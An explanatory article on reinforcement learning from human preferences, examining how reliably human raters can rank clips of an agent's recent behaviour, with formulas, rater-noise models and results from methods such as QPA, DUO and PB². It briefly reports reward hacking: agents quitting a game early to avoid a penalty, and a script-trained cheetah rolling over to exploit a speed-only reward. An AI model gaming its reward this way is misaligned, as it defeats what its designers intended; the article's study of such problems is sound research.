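# Can human raters reliably rank the recent behaviour of a learning agent?

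## How comparisons by people train an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts itself to collect more of it. Usually an engineer writes the rule that produces the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot. It also describes agents that found loopholes in their reward rules, such as quitting a game early to avoid a penalty.

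Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces the hand-written reward rule with people's judgements. In one widely used form, a person watches two short samples of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and a second program uses many such choices to learn what to reward. The person need not be able to do the task. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the person to a sports coach, whose comments help an athlete the coach could never match. An older name for the method, preference-based reinforcement learning, dates from 2011, and researchers still use both.

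### A walker that has to learn to walk

An agent might, for example, learn to control a simulated walker with a torso and two jointed legs on a flat floor in a physics simulator. At each step, the simulator gives the agent a state (the angles of the joints, how fast they turn, and how high the torso is), and the agent picks an action (how hard to turn each joint). The **policy** is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from the state. At first the policy is close to random, so the walker twitches and falls over. Training gradually changes the policy.

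A **trajectory** is the full sequence of states and actions from one run. A **segment** is a short stretch of it, usually a second or two, which a person can watch as a clip. If the task has a known reward, such as points at every step for forward speed, the **return** of a segment is the sum of those points, and the **return gap** between two segments is the difference between their returns. Many agents also learn from a **replay buffer**, a store of past experience that includes both their early flailing and their most recent strides.

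In the Apple study *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a walker of this kind to stand, walk and run, as three separate tasks. Their procedure is a representative example of the whole loop.

1. The agent acts. For its first 1,000 steps the walker moved at random, and for 9,000 more it followed an exploration objective that had nothing to do with any of the tasks.
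2. The program chooses pairs of segments from the replay buffer. It draws many pairs at random, asks several reward models which clip a person would prefer, and keeps the pairs on which the models differ most. The name for that spread is ensemble disagreement.
3. People answer the **queries**. Each query is one pair, and the rater says which clip is the better example of walking.
4. The program fits the **reward model**, a neural network that scores behaviour, so that its scores reproduce the raters' choices.
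5. The policy trains on those scores as if they were real rewards. After 20,000 steps the program draws new pairs and the raters go back to work.

After ten rounds and 1,000 labelled pairs the questions stopped, and the policy trained on alone until step 500,000.

The raters' labels train the reward model, which trains the policy, which produces the clips the raters see next. Two sets of raters who start from identical clips will therefore see different ones by the second round. A query drawn from the whole buffer may pair a recent clip of the agent walking with an early one of it falling. In a **recent-policy query**, both clips come from the current policy or a very recent version of it. This often makes training more efficient because the labels correct the reward model on the agent's current behaviour.

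### From a choice to a reward

A rater gives one answer about a second or two of motion, while the reward model has to put a number on every step of it. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the sum of the reward model's scores over segment A, and R(B) for the sum over segment B. Then

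P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. If they are equal, it gives 50%. If A is ahead by 1, it gives about 73%, and if A is ahead by 2, about 88%. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings likewise gives the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting the model means adjusting its scores until these probabilities match what people chose. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

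loss = − [ μ(A) · log P(A preferred to B) + μ(B) · log P(B preferred to A) ]

Here μ records the rater's answer. If the rater chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. If the model assigned A a probability of 73%, the loss is about 0.31 when the rater picks A and about 1.31 when the rater picks B. For a tie, μ(A) and μ(B) are both one half, and the loss is lowest when the model scores the two segments equally.

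The formula implies that people often choose the worse clip when the sums are close and almost never when they are far apart. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) allows for errors even when the sums are far apart, by assuming that the rater answers at random on 10% of queries. This caps the model's confidence at 95%. If the model was 99.9% sure about a pair before this adjustment and the rater picks the other clip by mistake, the loss is about 3.0 instead of 6.9, so a single mistaken label affects the fit much less.

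The other assumption, that people judge by summed reward at all, has less support. Knox and colleagues (2022), whose work *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on, found that regret predicts human choices better. Regret is how far the agent's behaviour fell short of the best it could have done from where it was. A walker that starts a clip face down and gets up neatly may collect little reward for forward speed but still have low regret. A rater who thinks in terms of regret will prefer it to a walker that starts at a run and stumbles, a choice the summed-reward formula would treat as a mistake.

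### The experiments of 2017

Researchers had been training agents on people's preferences for some years before Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the method up to deep neural networks. Their set-up is still the standard one nine years later, and *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as the starting point for a study of labelling errors.

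"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested training from human comparisons on eight simulated robotics tasks, including a walker, and seven Atari games. The robotics clips lasted 1.5 seconds and the Atari clips about 1.7. People answered 700 queries for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game, at three to five seconds a query, so each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, but one of the researchers labelled two of the robotics tasks.

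A rater could answer "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The program recorded a tie as an even split and discarded the "can't tell" pairs. For the walker, raters were to choose the clip in which the joint connecting the three limbs moved further to the right, and to go by height if the two were roughly level. Raters were to judge only what they saw in the clip. In the Atari games, they were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. They also had to play the game for five minutes first, because a short clip often makes no sense to somebody who has never played. For a pendulum-balancing task, raters were told to expect many ties in which the pendulum had fallen.

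Short clips were a compromise. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening.

People gave a quarter of the robotics labels before training began, by comparing examples of an untrained network's behaviour. They were then asked for comparisons less often as training went on. For each query, the program considered ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which three reward models disagreed most.

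With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robotics tasks. The Atari results were less consistent. Christiano and colleagues ran the same experiments with a **scripted rater**, a program that picks whichever clip has the higher true return. Depending on the robotics task, people's labels were between half as useful as the script's and equally useful. These comparisons are somewhat uncertain because each human curve comes from a single run, while the scripted curves average three or five. The researchers used only scripted labels when they removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

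### Four things "reliable" can mean

When somebody calls human labels reliable, or noisy, they may have any of four properties in mind.

**Accuracy** is the share of labels that match the ordering given by a known reward, so measuring it requires a task that already has a written reward. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), an early follow-up to the 2017 work, reports that its human annotators made mistakes on 5 to 10% of labels. In *AlignDiff* (2023), raters compared walker clips on one attribute at a time, and their labels matched the simulator's measurements about 86% of the time for speed and 84% for torso height. Most of the mismatches came from raters who called the two clips equal, and excluding those answers raises the figures to 97% and 98%.

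*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human labels in two datasets of a simulated hand turning a pen contradicted the true reward 60% and 55% of the time. The paper calls this noise, but it seems at least as likely that the raters were judging by something other than that reward, since carelessness would push the figure towards 50%, not past it.

**Agreement** is how often different raters give the same answer to the same query. Measuring it does not require a known reward, so it is often the only check available. For example, nobody has a formula for how human a walk looks, but the annotators in *AlignDiff* agreed on that attribute 72% of the time, compared with 84% for speed.

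Raw percentages flatter the raters, since two people who toss coins over left and right will agree half the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this when there are many raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is the share of all possible pairs of raters who gave the same answer to a query, averaged over the queries. The chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each answer's overall share in the whole dataset. A kappa of 1 means that raters always agree, 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce, and negative values mean they agree less than that.

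Suppose 50 people answer every query, as in the study by Metcalf and colleagues, and 40 of them always agree, choosing left on half the queries and right on the other half, while the other 10 choose the opposite. Two raters picked at random then agree about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.35. That counts as only "fair" on the usual scale, even though 80% of people give the same answer to each query. Kappa can also look poor when one answer is much more common than the others. If nine answers in ten are "tie", chance agreement is already above 0.8, and a few dissenters are enough to lower kappa.

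**Consistency** is whether a rater gives the same answer when asked the same question twice. Researchers measure it much less often. The platform that Metcalf and colleagues used did not let anyone label a pair twice, so their 50 labels per pair can't be used to measure it. The closest evidence for moving agents comes from scores rather than choices between two clips. In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021), four people each scored 200 duplicate samples of a robot moving among people. On one of the two questions, the raters' agreement with themselves was "almost perfect" by the customary scale, and their agreement with each other was mostly a grade lower.

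People seem less consistent when choosing between language-model answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and made the same choice 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much" better and 59% when they had called it "slightly" better, though the 59% rests on just 29 comparisons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined existing datasets and found that the typical annotator in one of them gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar prompts they had rated. Because the prompts were not identical, annotators may have had good reason for some of those conflicts.

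**Usefulness** is whether the labels produce a better policy, which is what the whole exercise is for.

The four often don't rise and fall together. Raters can agree and all be "wrong". *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes comparisons in which most of the labellers preferred the segment with the lower return because the other one looked clumsy, even though the returns were displayed above the clips. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether the written reward or human judgement is supposed to be the standard. Written rewards can also include things that raters can't see. The original robotics tasks penalised large forces in the joints, and Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because it doesn't show in a video. Raters can also each be perfectly consistent and still disagree, if one cares about speed and another about posture.

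Usefulness is the hardest of the four to predict from the others. Metcalf and colleagues trained some walkers on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement and others on 100 random pairs. On the walking task, the high-agreement group reached 56% of the return achieved with the true reward, and the random group reached 87%. Training on the 100 pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst result, 49%. A plausible reason is that people agree most on easy pairs, from which a reward model has little left to learn. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had reported something similar for text. Agreement averaged about 73%, yet leaving out the workers who agreed least with others did not help.

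These distinctions begin to matter when people compare clips of the agent's recent behaviour. Such pairs are hard to rank because both clips may show a body thrashing on the floor early in training, or nearly the same gait late in training. The question is whether people can rank them well enough, and in which of the four senses, to keep their mistakes from cancelling the gain in training efficiency. Tests with a scripted rater cannot answer this, because a program that reads the true return doesn't make the mistakes people make when clips are confusing.

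## Why pairs are drawn from the agent's recent behaviour

A training program can avoid showing people two clips that look alike by drawing easier pairs from the replay buffer. But labels on older behaviour helped the agent less than researchers had expected, so they began asking people to compare clips of its recent behaviour instead.

For years, most work on choosing pairs focused on finding those that would improve the reward model most. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark whose code many later studies build on, compares several rules, including picking pairs at random, picking those for which the reward models' predictions are least certain, and spreading the picks across the available behaviour. The more elaborate rules often did little better than random choice. Christiano and colleagues had already found in 2017 that choosing the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most made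 results worse on some tasks.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed as an explanation that a reward model can improve across the whole range of possible behaviour and still be poor at judging what the agent is doing now. In their example, a robot called Bob is trying to pick up blocks, but the program asks the overseer about some other behaviour. The overseer's answer amounts to "don't hurt people", which is good advice but doesn't help Bob pick up a block. They call this mismatch between the queries and the agent's current behaviour query-policy misalignment.

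Once a walker can walk, its policy no longer reaches states where it is lying on the ground. A rater's judgement that lying on its back is better than lying on its face may still be correct, and it would matter if the walker started falling again. But people will answer only a limited number of questions, and this label uses up one of them without helping to improve the walker's gait.

The replay buffer causes the problem because it keeps old clips. Agents that learn only from fresh experience have no such clips to ask raters about, but they need much more experience to learn the same task.

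Hu and colleagues first showed the effect in a simple navigation task. A point starts near one corner of a square and has to reach the opposite corner, moving at most one unit along each axis per step. A scripted rater compared five-step segments by their distance from the goal and gave only eight labels in total. Every version of the experiment started with a random pair. After that, one version chose pairs at random from the buffer, another chose them by ensemble disagreement, and a third chose them only from recent segments. The first two often selected segments from parts of the square that the current policy rarely visited. The version with recent segments learned faster, and its learned reward discouraged detours more strictly than the distance rule used for the labels.

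The check, repeated on the simulated walker and a simulated running cheetah, measured how likely the current policy was to produce the actions in each queried segment. The likelihood was low with disagreement-based selection. Choosing only from recent trajectories, with no other change, raised both the likelihood and the agent's final performance.

### Where the reward model has to be accurate

The agents in these experiments use the reward model's scores to learn a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ for each step of delay. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher estimates.

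Errors can enter in two places. The reward model may score a step wrongly, and the Q-function may add up those scores wrongly. Let ε be the reward model's average error per step and α the Q-function's average error in adding up the learned rewards, both measured only over the states and actions that the current policy visits. Appendix A of Hu and colleagues' paper shows that

average error of the value estimates ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

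The first term is a sum over time, so an error of ε at every step, discounted by γ each time, adds up to ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ). The experiments used γ = 0.99, so an average error of 0.01 per step can make the estimated value wrong by as much as 1.

The formula does not include states that the policy never visits, so a label that corrects the reward model only in those states does not change the bound. This is the theoretical argument for asking raters about recent behaviour.

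Hu and colleagues offer the bound as an aid to intuition, but it is limited even for that purpose. The proof assumes that the states one step ahead have the same distribution as the states visited now, which is only approximately true when a run starts in one place and ends in another. The bound also applies to the current policy, which training is meant to change. A slightly better walker reaches slightly different states, where the reward model may be less accurate. Finally, the bound takes ε as given. Labels on recent behaviour reduce ε only if they are mostly right, and the proof does not address whether a person can tell two recent clips apart.

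### The method

Hu and colleagues named their method QPA, for query-policy alignment. It takes about 20 lines of code on top of the *B-Pref* framework.

1. The agent acts. The program stores every step in the replay buffer and also keeps the last ten trajectories in a small separate buffer, where each new trajectory pushes out the oldest.
2. When a labelling session is due, the program cuts segments of 50 steps from those ten trajectories and pairs them at random. It uses a single reward model, so there is no disagreement to measure.
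3. The rater picks the better segment in each pair.
4. The program cuts 20 pairs of shorter snippets from each labelled pair, gives them all the original label and fits the reward model to them. It then uses the updated model to rescore everything in the replay buffer.
5. The Q-function and policy train on batches of past steps, half from the whole replay buffer and half from the last ten trajectories. Once the labels run out, the program goes back to using the whole buffer for every batch.

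A run in the locomotion tasks lasts 1,000 steps, so the ten most recent trajectories cover the last 10,000. The walker's labelling sessions were 20,000 steps apart, so raters saw behaviour only from the second half of each interval. The policy keeps changing during those 10,000 steps, and the two clips usually come from slightly different versions of it. Running one frozen policy just to produce clips would remove that difference, but Hu and colleagues decided against it because it would require extra simulation.

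The standard methods compared with QPA drew their queries from the last 100 trajectories, so the comparison is between the last ten trajectories and the last 100, not between recent behaviour and the agent's whole history. For the walker, though, the last 100 trajectories were nearly the whole history, because the questions ended at around step 200,000 and for half of that time the agent had produced no more than 100 trajectories.

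### Results with a scripted rater

A scripted rater gave every label in the main benchmarks, and it chose the higher return however small the difference.

Hu and colleagues compared three methods on six locomotion tasks and three tasks in which a robot arm opens or unlocks something, with five training runs each. The methods were QPA; PEBBLE, a 2021 method by Lee, Smith and Abbeel that most later methods build on; and SURF, a 2022 extension of PEBBLE that also uses the reward model's high-confidence predictions as labels for more pairs. PEBBLE and SURF chose pairs by ensemble disagreement, and all three methods received the same number of labels. The last column of the table gives the result of training on the true reward.

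| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, run | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, run | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walk | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped, run | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, stand | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Door, unlock | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
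| Drawer, open | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Door, open | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

The locomotion figures are average returns and the others are success rates. QPA beat the other two label-based methods on every task, but some of the margins are weak evidence. In the door-unlocking task, it led PEBBLE by six percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 38 for each method. The walking result is much more convincing, with a lead of 414 points over PEBBLE and standard deviations of 133 and 163.

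QPA differs from PEBBLE in more than the age of its clips, so we can't tell from these totals how much recency contributed. Hu and colleagues also added QPA's changes to PEBBLE one at a time. Using recent pairs helped, but the best results also required training batches made up of half recent data. The snippets helped on most tasks.

Hu and colleagues isolated recency better in another experiment, which kept QPA as it was but took 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer. Performance on the locomotion tasks fell. They argue that a random search through old experience finds high-reward behaviour only by luck, so labels on old experience tend to be wasted. This is good evidence for recent-policy queries when the rater is perfect, but the rater here was a script, which gains nothing from the easier pairs that the whole buffer may offer a person.

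The size of the small buffer matters too. QPA lost its advantage on the running quadruped when the buffer held 50 trajectories. Cutting the buffer from ten trajectories to five did not reliably help, and Hu and colleagues suggest that pairs from a very small buffer are too similar to teach the reward model much. Every label was correct, so if they are right, similar pairs are a problem even without rater error.

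However, Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Eberhard and colleagues in which choosing pairs by the spread of the models' predictions worked better than choosing them by recency alone.

### One test with people

In Appendix E, Hu and colleagues report a small experiment on the running cheetah with 100 human labels, all given by two of the paper's authors. QPA again learned clearly faster than PEBBLE.

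The cheetah trained by people also looked better. The one trained by the script moved more aggressively and sometimes rolled over, because the written reward counted only forward speed. In one pair, a cheetah stood still in one clip and lay back while sliding slightly forward in the other. The script ranked the second clip higher, which a person would normally not do, according to the paper.

This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how reliably people rank recent clips. The labellers knew the method and what it was supposed to achieve. They could skip any pair they found hard, and the program did not count skipped pairs towards the 100. If recent pairs led to more skipping, the result would not include the extra time the labellers spent. The appendix does not give the number of skipped pairs or how often the two labellers agreed.

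### Adding variety to recent pairs

Later methods have tried to keep the benefit of recency while avoiding repetitive questions. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), short for "diverse, uncertain, on-policy", filters the buffer first for on-policy behaviour, then for uncertainty, and finally for diversity.

It starts by scoring each stored trajectory by how probable its actions are under the current policy:

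O(τ) = Σ log π(a | s), summed over the steps of trajectory τ

Segments come only from trajectories that score above the buffer's average. An old trajectory therefore remains eligible if the agent would still behave that way, whereas QPA drops it once there are ten newer ones. The program then discards pairs on which all three reward models favour the same segment and ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability. It then groups these pairs by how the two segments' predicted rewards differ from step to step, and shows the rater one pair from each group.

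With a scripted rater, DUO did better than PEBBLE, SURF and QPA on most of seven tasks, though it finished slightly behind QPA on the running cheetah. It also fell a little behind QPA when the script gave wrong answers at a fixed rate. Part of DUO's advantage may come from timing, because it often uses fewer questions per session and so its labels last longer into training. The other methods improved when Feng and colleagues spread out their questions in the same way, but DUO still did better.

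Feng and colleagues also ran a test with one person, who already knew the task and answered 150 queries for each of two methods. The goal was for a four-legged robot to stand up and wave its right hind leg. The agent trained with DUO succeeded in all ten evaluations, and the one trained with PEBBLE hardly stood up. The test did not include QPA, so it can't show whether adding variety improved on recency alone.

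The variety in DUO is also between questions, so the program doesn't ask nearly the same thing twice in a session. The two clips in a question may still be very hard to tell apart.

*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) addresses that second problem by training three policies at once. One is trained only on the learned reward. The other two earn a bonus for visiting states that distinguish them from the rest, but only while their return stays within 10% of the first policy's. Each query can then compare two current policies that are about equally good but behave differently.

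The scripted rater imitates one human weakness by answering at random when two returns are close. At the strictest setting, returns count as close when they differ by less than 10% of the larger one, so the rater chooses at random between segments worth 40 and 37 points. When the rater made no errors, PB² and QPA performed about equally. When it answered close pairs at random, PB² reached a return of about 750 on the walking task, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE.

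That result is the clearest sign in this literature that recent-policy queries may lose much of their value when raters can't separate close pairs. However, the errors came from a rule that Driss and colleagues chose, and no person labelled anything in the study. A human rater might do better than the rule on a close pair, because two clips with similar returns can look quite different, or worse on a pair with very different returns. PB² also didn't always beat QPA. In a navigation task, it was far ahead after four labels but slightly behind after ten.

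Using three policies was not enough by itself. When Driss and colleagues replaced the bonus with a separate reward model for each policy, the reward models were so similar that the method performed much like QPA.

In *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that a reward model fails on trajectories unlike those it has labels for, and that failures close to the current policy do the most harm because the next update depends on them. Their method has the agent explore behaviour near the current policy that the labels cover poorly, and its queries mix familiar and unfamiliar trajectories. This addresses the gap in Hu and colleagues' bound, which covers only the states the policy visits now, not those it is about to visit. *UBP2* (2026) ranks candidate pairs from the whole replay buffer regardless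 of recency, favouring those that combine high predicted preference with uncertainty about the reward.

Few of these methods are designed to choose questions that are easy to answer. A table in the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues lists what each query-selection method takes into account. Three of the works in the table favour data from the current policy and two favour simple questions, but none does both.

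### How close two runs of one policy are

Concern about near-identical pairs slightly predates QPA. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) describes an agent that plans over several rounds, imagining many action sequences, keeping the best and generating new ones near them. The paper warns that taking pairs only from the last round could force people to compare trajectories that are too similar, making their labels unreliable, so the program draws pairs from every round. The paper gives this as a reason for its design and does not measure the effect, but some arithmetic gives an idea of how large it could be.

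Suppose that the returns of one policy, over many runs, follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Take two independent runs. Their difference averages zero, because both have the same mean, and it has a standard deviation of √2 × s, because the variances add. The average absolute size of such a difference is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so

average return gap = √(2/π) × √2 × s = 2s/√π ≈ 1.13s

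With s = 20, the average gap is about 23 points. In half of all pairs, the two runs are within 19 points of each other, and in more than a quarter they are within 10. The gap doesn't depend on the policy's average return, so runs from a policy that averages 300 are as close to each other as runs from one that averages 700, if the two policies are equally variable. If a pair contains one run from each policy, the runs differ by about 400 points.

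Most pairs from a whole buffer are less lopsided than that. If the agent's average return has climbed steadily from 100 to 700, two runs picked at random from its history differ on average by about 200 points, a third of the range. That is still roughly nine times the gap between two runs of the latest policy.

The contrast is probably smaller for the clips that people actually see. A run of 1,000 steps contains 20 segments of 50 steps, so policies that average 300 and 700 points per run earn about 15 and 35 per segment, a gap of 20. If the segments of a run vary independently, each has a standard deviation of about 4.5, and two segments from the same policy differ by about 5 on average. The mixed pair's gap is then four times as large as the recent pair's, compared with nearly 18 times for whole runs. If a good run is instead slightly better throughout, the ratio stays near 18. Real walkers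 presumably fall somewhere in between. A clip of a walker getting up would be easy to tell apart from a clip of it in full stride, even though both came from the same policy.

The normal distribution is also a simplifying assumption. A walker might earn 700 points in four runs out of five and fall over in the fifth, earning 100. About a third of its pairs would then differ by 600 points, and the rest would not differ at all. The average gap would be 192 points, but no pair a rater saw would have a gap near that size. QPA's ten trajectories also come from a policy that is still changing, and fast improvement would widen the gaps between them.

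A policy's returns don't necessarily become more uniform as it improves. With 60, 100 and 150 labels, QPA's average return on the walking task rose from 672 to 803 to 862, while the standard deviation barely changed (129, 133 and 128). PEBBLE's standard deviation rose from 103 to 163 as its average rose from 205 to 389 between 60 and 100 labels. These figures combine differences between five separately trained agents with differences between runs of the same agent, so they can't be used as values of s, but they are a reason not to assume that recent pairs always get closer late in training. The agents trained on the true reward varied far less, with a standard deviation of 22 around an average of 949. If that were the spread of a single policy, two of its runs would differ by about 25 points on average, or less than 3% of the return.

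## How a small difference becomes a wrong label

Two runs of one policy may differ by 25 points, but a rater sees two short clips without the points. A wrong label can occur because the rater missed a visible difference, because the clips didn't show the difference, or because the rater saw everything but cared about something other than the points. The label looks the same in every case, so telling the causes apart requires a model of the rater.

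### What the Bradley-Terry formula predicts

The formula that turns choices into rewards also gives a prediction of how often a rater will be wrong. Suppose a rater's impression of each clip is its true return plus a random error. If the errors follow a slightly lopsided bell curve, the Gumbel distribution, then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/β))

How often a rater is right depends on the return gap relative to β, the size of the rater's noise, measured in the same points as the return. With a gap of 2β, the rater is right 88% of the time. This falls to 62% with a gap of 0.5β and 52% with a gap of 0.1β, barely better than chance.

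By the estimates in the previous section, two 50-step clips from policies that average 300 and 700 points per run differ by about 20 points, and two clips from the same policy differ by about 5. If β is 10 points, the rater ranks the first pair correctly 88% of the time and the second 62%. But 10 is only an illustrative value, and a small return gap is a problem only if it is small compared with the rater's noise. With a β of 2, the rater would rank the second pair correctly 92% of the time.

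Raters agree with each other less often as they become less accurate. Two raters who are each right 88% of the time, independently, agree on 79% of queries. At 62% accuracy they agree on 53%, which is close to the 50% expected from coin tosses, even though each rater still does better than chance.

Raters often mislabel close pairs, but each mistake loses little return. The average loss per comparison is the gap in return times the chance of a mistake. With a β of 10, that is 2.4 points for a gap of 20, 1.9 for a gap of 5, and 0.5 for a gap of 1. The loss peaks at 2.8 points, when the gap is about 13 and the rater is right 78% of the time. By this measure, moderately hard pairs lose more return on average than nearly identical ones.

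The errors also carry some information. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent can play safe for 0 points or take a gamble with even odds of winning some amount or losing 10 points. The gamble is worth taking only if the win is above 10 points. A rater who never errs prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, whether the win is 9 points or 11, so the agent can't learn from perfect labels whether to gamble. A rater with a β of 10 would choose the win over the safe result 71% of the time if the win were 9 points and 75% of the time if it were 11, so the agent could learn whether to gamble from a large number of imperfect labels.

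### Raters who guess or skip

In the Bradley-Terry model, the rater becomes gradually less accurate as the gap between two clips shrinks. In threshold models, raters are perfect above some gap and can't rank the clips at all below it.

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, a method for choosing pairs that people can tell apart, use a scripted rater of this kind. It gives a random label whenever

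|R(τ₀) − R(τ₁)| < ε · R_avg

R(τ₀) and R(τ₁) are the true returns of the whole runs the two clips came from, and R_avg is the average return of the ten most recent runs. The experiments set ε to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Above the threshold, the script picks the clip with the higher return.

If the last ten runs averaged 700 points and ε is 0.1, the threshold is 70 points. In the previous section's example, the runs of one policy had a standard deviation of 20 points, so only about one pair in 75 differs by more than the threshold. This rater would label almost every recent pair by tossing a coin. The threshold also rises as the agent improves. It would have been only 10 points when the average return was 100.

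The rule compares whole runs, so the script's errors don't depend on how different the clips look. Suppose two runs end with 690 and 700 points, and the clips show one walker falling over and the other in full stride. The script picks at random, although the better clip is obvious. If the runs scored 300 and 700 but both clips show an ordinary stride, the script never makes a mistake. Mu and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that people judge a policy by its overall effectiveness, but a rater who sees 50 steps out of 1,000 can't know the overall result.

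A later method from the same group uses a more plausible rule. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, work with agents that learn from a fixed store of past behaviour. Their scripted rater skips a pair whenever

|R(σ₀) − R(σ₁)| < ε · H · r_avg

Here R(σ₀) and R(σ₁) are the returns of the two clips, H is the number of steps in a clip, and r_avg is the average true reward per step in the store. H · r_avg is therefore the return of an average clip. If that is 30 points, the script skips pairs whose returns differ by less than 15 points when ε is 0.5, and by less than 21 when ε is 0.7. The experiments use these two values of ε. The reward model is not trained on skipped pairs.

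The table compares the models for one pair of clips, with a β of 10 for the Bradley-Terry rater and a threshold of 15 points for the other two.

| Return gap | Bradley-Terry | Guesses below 15 | Skips below 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% correct | 50% correct | no label |
| 5 | 62% correct | 50% correct | no label |
| 20 | 88% correct | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| 40 | 98% correct | 100% correct | 100% correct |

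The row for a gap of 5 matters most for recent-policy queries. If people behave like the Bradley-Terry rater, extra labels can make up for the noise, because the majority of 25 independent raters would be right about 90% of the time. If people instead guess whenever the gap is below a threshold, the majority would still be right only half the time, and only showing them a different pair would help. Simulations with a scripted rater that guesses in this way, including the one in the *PB²* study, therefore assume something close to the worst case for recent pairs.

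How often a threshold leads to guessing depends on the pairs. With ε at 0.3, the script in *S-EPOA* could separate only 24% to 36% of the pairs that ensemble disagreement had selected, depending on the task. It guessed on the rest and would have got half of those right by chance, so its label accuracy would have been between 62% and 68%.

### Looking alike and being equally good

Both threshold rules use the difference in return between two clips as a proxy for the difference a rater can see. In *S-EPOA*, Mu and colleagues argue that pairs with similar returns show similar and often indistinguishable behaviour. That is often true of two clips from a well-trained agent, but clips with similar returns can also look very different, and clips that look alike can have different returns.

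| | Different worth | Equal worth |
|---|---|---|
| **Look different** | One walker strides along and the other lies on the floor. | One walker hops on one leg and the other shuffles on two, at the same speed and height. |
| **Look alike** | Two robot arms reach for a dial. One touches it and the other stops a few millimetres short. | Two strides of the same steady gait. |

Anybody can rank the striding walker above the one on the floor. The two identical strides are impossible to rank, but because neither is better, asking a rater to choose does no harm beyond wasting their time.

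The hopping and shuffling walkers earn equal returns, so a threshold script would choose between them at random or skip the pair, while people might all prefer the shuffle. Measured against the written reward, people's answers would be no better than random choices, but they may still contain the kind of judgement that the designers wanted from people.

Only the two robot arms differ in a way that matters but is hard to see. The arm that touches the dial can go on to turn it, and a rater who can't see the contact may well reward the arm that narrowly misses. Raters make a similar mistake when the difference isn't visible at all, as with the joint forces in the original robotics rewards.

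A small return gap is therefore a poor guide to how harmful a pair is. Raters can easily mislabel two recent clips with almost the same return, but by definition the mistake gives up very little return. The harmful pairs are recent clips that look much alike but differ substantially in return. Finding out how common these are would require an experiment that varied the clips' visual similarity independently of their return gap.

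A small difference between clips can also matter when their returns are equal. Suppose two strides look alike and earn the same total reward, but in one the foot lands slightly too far forward and the walker falls a second after the clip ends. A rater who notices the foot will choose the other clip, but a script that sums the rewards will count that choice as no better than a guess.

### When the rater has a different standard

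Knox and colleagues' account of regret covers cases like the badly placed foot. For a task without random events, the regret of a clip is

regret(σ) = V(start) − [R(σ) + V(end)]

V is the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from a given state onwards. Regret is therefore the amount of reward that the agent threw away during the clip, including reward it can no longer earn afterwards. A clip of perfect behaviour has a regret of zero, however few points it contains. To predict choices, Knox and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry form and put regret in place of return:

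P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B)))

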